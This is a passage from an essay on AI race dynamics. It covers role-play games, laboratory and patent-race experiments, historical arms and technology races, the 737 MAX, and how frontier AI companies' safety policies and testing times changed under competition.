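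Carlsmith also considers the reply that every company should follow the rule it would like all of them to follow, and so drop out. He rejects it because such a rule only helps if others would follow it too, and some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's departure would not stop them. This argument addresses calls for one company to quit alone, but doesn't count against a ban that governments enforce on everybody, which Carlsmith supports.

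One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called Carlsmith's essay a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, although Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. The reader also said that he had overlooked an obvious alternative, campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the same considerations differently. Carlsmith does argue that people can promote restraint from inside a company, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. He doesn't show that he would achieve more there than as a campaigner, and he admits that he is unsure.

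On LessWrong, a reader asked why Carlsmith, who might have to judge whether Claude was safe, would accept shares that could lose their value if he judged it unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that owning shares hardly affected his own decisions, and another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider if his role changed.

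Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described what would make him stop if he ran such a company. He would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he could not tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. He would ask people who knew the other companies whether an announcement would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh and keep racing.

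## Experiments and role-play games about racing

Whether rivals would follow or keep racing if one company slowed down depends partly on how people behave under competitive pressure. Researchers have studied this by putting people in simulated races, but the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from a role-play game about AI, one laboratory experiment about AI and a handful of experiments about patents.

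### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the race to build transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which they draw on in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

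Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either decision secret. Teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, another roll determines whether that AI is safe.

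When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but those trying to reach the most advanced AI ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait. No team ever delayed because of safety concerns.

Many of these players were worried about AI. In at least 25 of the games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Because they were playing roles, they may have done what they thought an executive would do, even though one might expect them to be more careful than real executives. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the final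 turn, when a team that waited might never get to deploy it. A real company that waits six months can still release its model afterwards.

Some players did hold back earlier in the game. Pausing to check that the most advanced AI would be safe, before anyone reached it, often led to a better ending. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and cheating was common. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity did not. The facilitator also told the teams how easy cheating would be, based on how much work they had put into verification. This builds in the assumption that verification helps, so the game can't test it.

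Games often ended badly because the team in second place would not accept losing. In quite a few games, a government and its allied company attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams also stole each other's AI, so a lead built over a whole game could disappear in one turn. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take its chip factories, and in a few games a team used nuclear weapons. Even without a war, several teams might deploy at once, and one unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly.

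The race models leave out these attacks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a big lead lets the leader be careful because a laggard can only catch up by cutting its own safety work. If a laggard can also steal from the leader or bomb it, a big lead gives the leader much less room to be careful.

Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. The chances were best when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed a treaty with strict verification. It also helped if they promised that each country could keep its own form of government whoever got the AI first, because that made losing the race less frightening. Even then, the ending usually depended on a roll of the dice.

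How often players raced in the game is weak evidence of how often real companies would race. The game's designers wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Their main purpose was to teach players about the risks. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later supplied the recollections that the paper is based on. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly reports "many" or "few" instead of counts. The game is more useful for finding possibilities that a formal model leaves out than for estimating how likely they are.

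It also reveals little about China. Players on the Chinese team tended to take safety at least as seriously as those on the American team, but most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

Laboratory experiments are much less realistic, but they have fixed rules and allow exact counts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 paid participants from the research website Prolific completed an online game in which pairs of players represented rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned about 3p more. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest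 won £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe put the winner's money at risk. In one version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 60% chance of losing everything earned in the race, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance. The maximum risk was 10% in another version and 90% in the third. The loser faced no such risk and kept the small payments from each round.

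The next table compares the players' choices from the second round on with the predictions of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicted figures. The expected earnings follow from the rules of the game.

| Maximum risk | Each player's expected earnings if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
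|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 2% | 56% |

Players were less reckless than the model predicted when the maximum risk was 10% or 60%, and far more reckless when it was 90%. The experimenters had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common, by about a third of a standard deviation, in the 10% version, which the experimenters added later. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

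The rival's previous move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% chance. Players seem to have matched their rivals' risks to avoid falling behind. But the experimenters looked for this pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, and its size depends on the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe after a rival's Unsafe move were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high in one that allowed for some pairs being generally more prone to Unsafe play. Chance alone could plausibly explain the smaller figure.

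The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a clean test would put some players behind at random, which the experimenters did not do.

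Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. An unsafe winner also lost only their own money, whereas in most AI race models a disaster hurts everyone. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do well by staying half a step behind and letting the other take the risk, but this strategy wouldn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

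The participants were about 28 on average, 44% were South African, and they were playing for a few pounds. It is hard to say whether the head of an AI company, with billions at stake, would take more or fewer risks. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Asilomar principles against racing, funded one of the two experimenters. The funding is no reason to distrust the data, especially since the experimenters reported that their main hypotheses had failed, but this is another game about racing designed by people concerned about racing.

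Language models would be cheaper players than people, but they are poor substitutes. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56% for the human players. Each model's play also tended to vary much less than the humans'. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but the pattern reversed when the prompt gave it a risk-tolerant personality. In a separate test, another small model could recall the rules 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

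### Patent races

Economists began running experiments on patent races long before the current AI boom. The players choose how much to invest and have no safety work to cut, so these experiments show how hard people compete but not what risks they take to win.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people in Montreal each compete in ten two-player races, for a total of 470 races. In each round, a player could buy one point of progress for 5 cents, two points for 20 cents, or none. If both players bought points, each got an extra one. The first to reach 16 points won 5 Canadian dollars.

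In theory, tied players should buy two points every round. Once one player is at least two points ahead, the other should give up, and the leader should then buy just one point a round until they win. In practice, tied players bought about 1.7 points a round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. Some followers were only one point behind, when it can still make sense in theory to keep trying. But players also wasted money in races that began with a gap of two or four points, which in theory should not happen. Most of the followers' spending was futile, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

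A clear lead made rivals try less hard but did not make them quit, and leaders did not relax as much as they could have. A careful AI company that hopes to use its lead for safety work might likewise find that its rivals keep racing and that it slows down less than it could. People behaved more as the theory predicts after playing more races, but the developers of transformative AI may race only once.

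Other patent-race experiments have found different effects of having a lead. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not too far behind, and that a widening gap did not lead to the monopoly that theory predicts. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), where the race went on indefinitely with a series of prizes, one player usually did become an entrenched leader. The results seem to depend heavily on the rules of the race, which is a reason for caution in applying any of them to AI.

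The results agree more closely that people respond only weakly to changes in incentives. In Breitmoser and colleagues' experiment, small rule changes should have determined whether competition lasted at all, but players changed their strategies far less than predicted. Players in the AI experiment were similarly insensitive when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. Real decision-makers would therefore probably change course more gradually than in Stafford and colleagues' model, where both states suddenly become reckless once a technology's risk falls below 17%. However, governments and large companies can pay analysts to do the calculations that participants have to do in their heads.

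Few of these experiments address measures that might slow a race. Players in the AI experiment and in Kassab and Xie's could always see their rival's progress, so neither study can test the prediction by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revealing capabilities makes lopsided races safer and close ones more dangerous. The high spending of tied players fits the prediction about close races.

Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Players of Intelligence Rising also tended to break their agreements late in the game. In the AI experiment, players were anonymous strangers who could not make binding promises or inspect each other's work. The experimenters suggest that future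 studies test whether monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns stop one player's unsafe choice from prompting another's.

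## Past technology races and past restraint

Players in laboratory races had only a few pounds at stake, but the historical cases cited in arguments about AI involved real weapons, experiments and aircraft. People who think restraint is naive often point to the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Those who favour restraint point to the missile gap, the 1974 pause in genetic engineering and the safety of airlines. Since people picked these cases to win arguments, counting how many support each position would prove little. The details are more useful, because they show what rivals believed about each other and whether they were right.

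### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the Allies did not know what German physicists were doing with it. But the German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just getting started.

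The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos in 1944. According to Digital Commonwealth, he was convinced that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany was no longer a contender.

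Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. They most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure could not change his colleagues' minds because they did not know why he left. Security officers had a file that falsely accused him of spying, and although they conceded it was worthless, they made him keep his motive secret. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In the race models, too, one party's restraint affects the others only if they can see it.

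Rotblat wrote some forty years later and did not claim to remember Groves's exact words, but the dates are not in doubt. The project cost about $2 billion, and its bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Japan three months after Germany had surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, and it continued after its original rival was gone. A developer that cites a particular rival to justify its speed could say in advance what it will do if that rival turns out to be far behind.

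### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, but nearly everyone in Washington was astonished, as York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger one.

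The US government's nuclear agency asked its scientific advisers, led by former Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), none of the eight members present supported one. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but they feared that a bomb with no limit to its power would become a weapon of genocide. They still wanted more atomic bombs, including for the battlefield, and supported experiments that used a little fusion to make those bombs more efficient.

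Six of the eight advisers wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, which they saw as a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway and used it, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought it could probably detect preparations for a test even without inspectors. President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950.

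The Soviet programme was already official. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over American design ideas in March 1948. Soviet leaders took them as evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and in June they ordered their own scientists to work on a hydrogen bomb. The American work they were responding to had low priority at the time and, as York notes, had produced no practical result.

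American restraint would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back. Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb, later thought his government would have seen such restraint "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity" and pressed ahead in either case, according to a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. He and his colleagues were sincere about their work. According to AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he felt an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", and he described his position in those years as almost a mirror image of Edward Teller's.

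The committee's other argument, that the United States could safely be second, did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, tested it by imagining that the United States had held back while the Soviets carried on. He assumed that the large Soviet test of August 1953, which used some fusion, would then have alarmed the Americans into starting a crash programme.

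| | First American test of a full hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between late 1955 and spring 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between late 1955 and spring 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by a few months at most, and it takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. The United States would meanwhile have had a large stock of atomic bombs, some perhaps as powerful as the 500-kiloton one it tested in 1952. York concludes that restraint would have been safe. He gives much less than even odds that it would have led to an agreement banning the weapon, but thinks the small risk was worth taking for even a small chance of one.

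York had to guess what drove the Soviet programme, and Soviet documents that came out later support part of his guess. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that a Soviet committee met about the bomb within four days of Truman's decision, and that the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria demanded every effort after the American test of 1952. Knowing that something works can help a rival more than stolen plans do. Fuchs had given Soviet physicists a form of the key idea in 1948, but they set it aside as too complicated. Another American test, in March 1954, convinced them that an efficient design existed, and they found it that March and April.

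Other details weaken York's argument. Soviet physicists began looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before the first American test, so they might have found it even without that test. His figure of two or three years for the delay is an informed guess.

York's argument applies to AI only if a country that comes second can still defend itself. A country with atomic bombs could tolerate getting the hydrogen bomb late. If a lead in AI let one country disable another's weapons, the slower country would have no such protection. But if the lead brought only better software and faster research, a delay of a few months would be about as harmless as York thought a delay in the hydrogen bomb would have been.

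### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and within weeks it launched the first satellite. In 1961 the Soviets had four such missiles. At the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American analysts had expected them to have several hundred by then, enough to destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

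A similar scare had come just before it. Analysts had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because the Soviets flew the same planes past foreign observers several times at a 1955 air show. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many. According to Kaplan, believers in the threat concluded that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500.

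The historian Tim Naftali told the panel that, according to Soviet records, Nikita Khrushchev knew he was behind the Americans and feared they would take advantage of it, so he bluffed. A Soviet spy who worked for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had access to secret American estimates of Soviet strength, so Khrushchev could learn how well the bluff was working.

Spy planes and then satellites exposed Khrushchev's exaggeration of Soviet missile strength. A history by the CIA (1975) treats the "missile gap" controversy as an information gap that opened in 1957 and closed in late 1961. In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961), analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive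 foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", which was the inference Khrushchev wanted people to draw.

The Air Force also had a financial interest in a large Soviet force, because it would justify buying more American missiles. But Kaplan thinks CIA analysts, who had no such interest, were also slow to accept the low numbers. Nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first, and a country with a few dozen missiles could not be planning that.

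John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. After he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him privately that it was a myth that had done the nation great harm. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, though nobody knows how many it would have built without the scare. The fear had some basis. In the same estimate, analysts credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

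The case is a warning against accelerating because of a rival's boasts or claims by people who would profit from a race. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that an American crash programme in AI could provoke the Chinese one it was supposed to beat. Still, Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, could not safely assume in 1958 that Khrushchev was bluffing, but he could and did pay for the planes and satellites that would settle the question.

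### A pause that held and a treaty that did not

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

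As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, the conference centre where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. The scientists replaced the pause with a scale of precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out a few experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded.

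The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg had feared, and the agency began to relax its rules within a few years. The pause had held up some experiments by about seven months, a modest delay for finding this out. This roughly fits the option value argument for waiting when a short wait can bring useful information.

The conditions were unusually favourable for restraint. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on the same public funders, and scientists had to publish their experiments to get credit for them. There was also hardly any money at stake. The rules came under strain once there was. In 1977 a San Francisco group competing with one at Harvard to isolate the rat insulin gene used genetic material that the agency had not yet approved. The next year the Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England, while the new company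 Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making the gene chemically, and won the race. Frontier AI companies already face the commercial pressure that biologists faced only after Asilomar.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning their development and production, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

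The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

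Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better. The United States had really stopped, but it could not prove this to people determined to think otherwise. Sakharov expected the same Soviet reaction to American restraint over the hydrogen bomb.

Keeping the promise did little to weaken the United States militarily, since it still had its nuclear weapons. But even under the treaty, one side could still make something deadly and lose control of it, which was the danger that mattered most to everyone else. A secret AI project that broke a pacing agreement would pose the same danger, even if it never gave its owner a useful lead.

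### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest commercial parallel to a race in which competitors cut safety. Boeing launched it in 2011, after its European rival Airbus won large orders for a more fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

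American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator. Its first finding, which Plane & Pilot reproduces, is that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

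The trade site AirlineRatings objects in *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* that the report's claim about competition rests partly on a newspaper article. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and had interviewed the managers in charge. Competition was probably one of several causes, and it is hard to say whether Boeing would have designed the software better with another year.

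Hurrying was unprofitable for Boeing. Its best-selling jet was grounded and the company lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). A company that had foreseen this would have accepted the delay, even if it cared only about profit.

The MAX is also an exception. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the risk of a fatal crash on an American or Canadian airline flight was about one in 25,000 in 1959, and flying has since become more than 1,000 times safer. That puts the risk below one in 25 million. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the risk on American airlines over the past five years at almost zero. Better engines and radar account for some of the improvement, and airlines competed fiercely for much of the time since 1959.

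Several institutions stop airlines and manufacturers from competing by cutting safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists advance approval of new designs, flight tests, compulsory reporting of accidents and, in some cases, criminal charges. The industry also shares a database of accidents and of "incidents", events that made an accident much more likely. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out before anyone gets hurt. Because the fire is recorded, every airline can learn from it before a similar one causes a crash.

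Will Hunt's interview-based study of AI adoption in aviation found what he called a race to the top, though a gentle one. Gupta (2020) summarises the study in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. Airlines first used AI to plan routes and predict repairs, where mistakes do less harm, and held back from letting it fly planes. Military aviation was even more cautious. Although profit margins were thin, Hunt saw little sign that competition would overwhelm safety.

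Hunt thought one reason was that a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines protested until Airbus withdrew it. Hunt published his study after the MAX crashes, and he rightly took the fines and lost orders that followed them as evidence of how severely the market punishes unsafe planes, though that punishment came after 346 people had died.

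*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that drug companies also compete to be first but seldom sacrifice safety to do so, because regulators can reject an unsafe drug, courts can make the company pay and doctors prefer proven treatments. It finds these pressures weak in AI, where few systems need approval, liability law is undeveloped and customers struggle to judge safety. Hunt's result shows that competition need not degrade safety, but it comes from an industry that had spent decades building the institutions AI lacks.

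Aviation also became safer through lessons from crashes. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. Investigators could study each wreck, and airlines could change the next plane. The same method would work for many AI failures, including attacks by stray agents that do little damage, but not for an irreversible first accident.

### Which features decided the outcome

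The table compares the cases in which somebody tried or proposed restraint with frontier AI.

| Case | Could outsiders check? | Reward for breaking ranks | Main parties | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Tests yes, laboratories no | Limited while both sides had atomic bombs | Two governments | None |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Largely, because scientists published | Scientific credit but little money | A small research field | Weak at first, then funders |
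| Biological weapons | Hardly | Small for a nuclear power | Many governments, two of them dominant | A Security Council with vetoes |
| Airliners | Yes, regulators see the designs | Billions in orders | Two large manufacturers | Regulators and courts |
| Frontier AI | Data centres yes, their use hardly | Disputed, possibly enormous | Several companies and at least two governments | Little so far |

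Verification mattered, but it was not enough. Satellites could count missile launchers, and they can find large data centres. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they could not show whether a Soviet institute was making vaccines or weapons. Checking that requires inspectors on site. People did check inside Boeing, but the regulator had delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that auditors must be independent. The same would apply to embedded evaluators, who would depend on the company for access.

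The benefits of winning are harder to compare. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that no country changed the balance of power by getting electricity, cars or computers first, because its rivals soon had them too. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. A country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, unless AI rapidly improved itself, in which case nobody would have time to correct a badly aligned system. The essay therefore accuses some people of inconsistently treating AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss safety and as a decisive weapon when they discuss China.

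That is a fair objection to anyone who holds both views, but there is a middle position, that a short lead could be valuable without runaway self-improvement. In the British hacking test, two new OpenAI models broke into the network every time and an older one never did, so a modest gap in general ability can determine whether a model succeeds at a particular task. If that task is breaking into a rival's military networks, the value of a short lead depends on how quickly the defender catches up, and none of these cases settles that.

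The number of parties made less difference than the models imply. A whole research field paused gene splicing, while just two governments failed to restrain the development of the hydrogen bomb. The biologists shared funders and journals and had little to gain by breaking the pause. AI companies share some investors, suppliers and potential recruits, who could put pressure on all of them, but the companies have far more to gain than the biologists did from going faster.

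The historical record is also biased, because successful restraint leaves little trace. Sweden worked towards an atomic bomb for years and then gave it up, but far fewer people know that story than the story of the Manhattan Project. Judging from famous cases therefore makes restraint seem rarer than it is. But secret cheating is also easy to miss. Many people could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success until 1989, when a defector revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Countries may be secretly violating some agreement that looks successful today.

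## How company safety promises changed under competition

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities in a company's AI models will trigger which safeguards. Such policies spread quickly between 2023 and 2025. Since then, several companies have weakened the promises that would be hardest to keep. Companies publish these policies and date each revision, so anyone can compare the versions.

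### How the policies spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top because both rivals adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

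However, governments were also asking for safety policies. In October 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced the work that became its framework. Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy and four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

At Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first policies in early February 2025. Anthropic had published its own more than 16 months earlier, so the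 deadline explains the timing much better than imitation does.

Imitation is easier to see in the policies' contents. In footnotes to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI links two new kinds of report to Anthropic's policy and credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. One criterion is that the danger could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta had published its framework just two months earlier, probably to meet a government deadline, but it still influenced a rival's policy.

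The Seoul commitments carried no penalties. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its promise. Google denied the accusation.

Laws now require some of what companies once promised voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and explain any important change. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI contain similar requirements. Anthropic says the companies' voluntary policies helped inform these rules, and Amodei says his company helped pass the laws in California and New York and another in Illinois. If so, imitation and government pressure worked together, as a few companies showed what a policy could look like and governments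 then required one from the rest.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, meaning large-scale manipulation of people by AI, shows the difference a legal requirement can make. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), it would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for misuse after release. A year later it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The European code covers harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's framework lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

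California's law does not set how strict a policy must be, so a company may weaken its policy as long as it does so openly. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, but METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

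Four days later, OpenAI gave its own account in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It said it had built a growing set of automated tests, and that experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

This is a reasonable answer for a model that differs little from the last one. Automated tests can repeat thousands of known questions overnight, but they are less likely to reveal an ability nobody thought to ask about. An early tester of GPT-4 needed two months to find some such abilities.

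Anthropic has described how rapid development makes both quick and slow tests inadequate. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A rule that made every developer wait for the trial would have solved the timing problem, though the results might still have been ambiguous.

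Longer intervals between tests can also look either careful or lax. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. No company publishes the hours it spends on testing each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether total effort has risen or fallen.

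### OpenAI's clause about rivals

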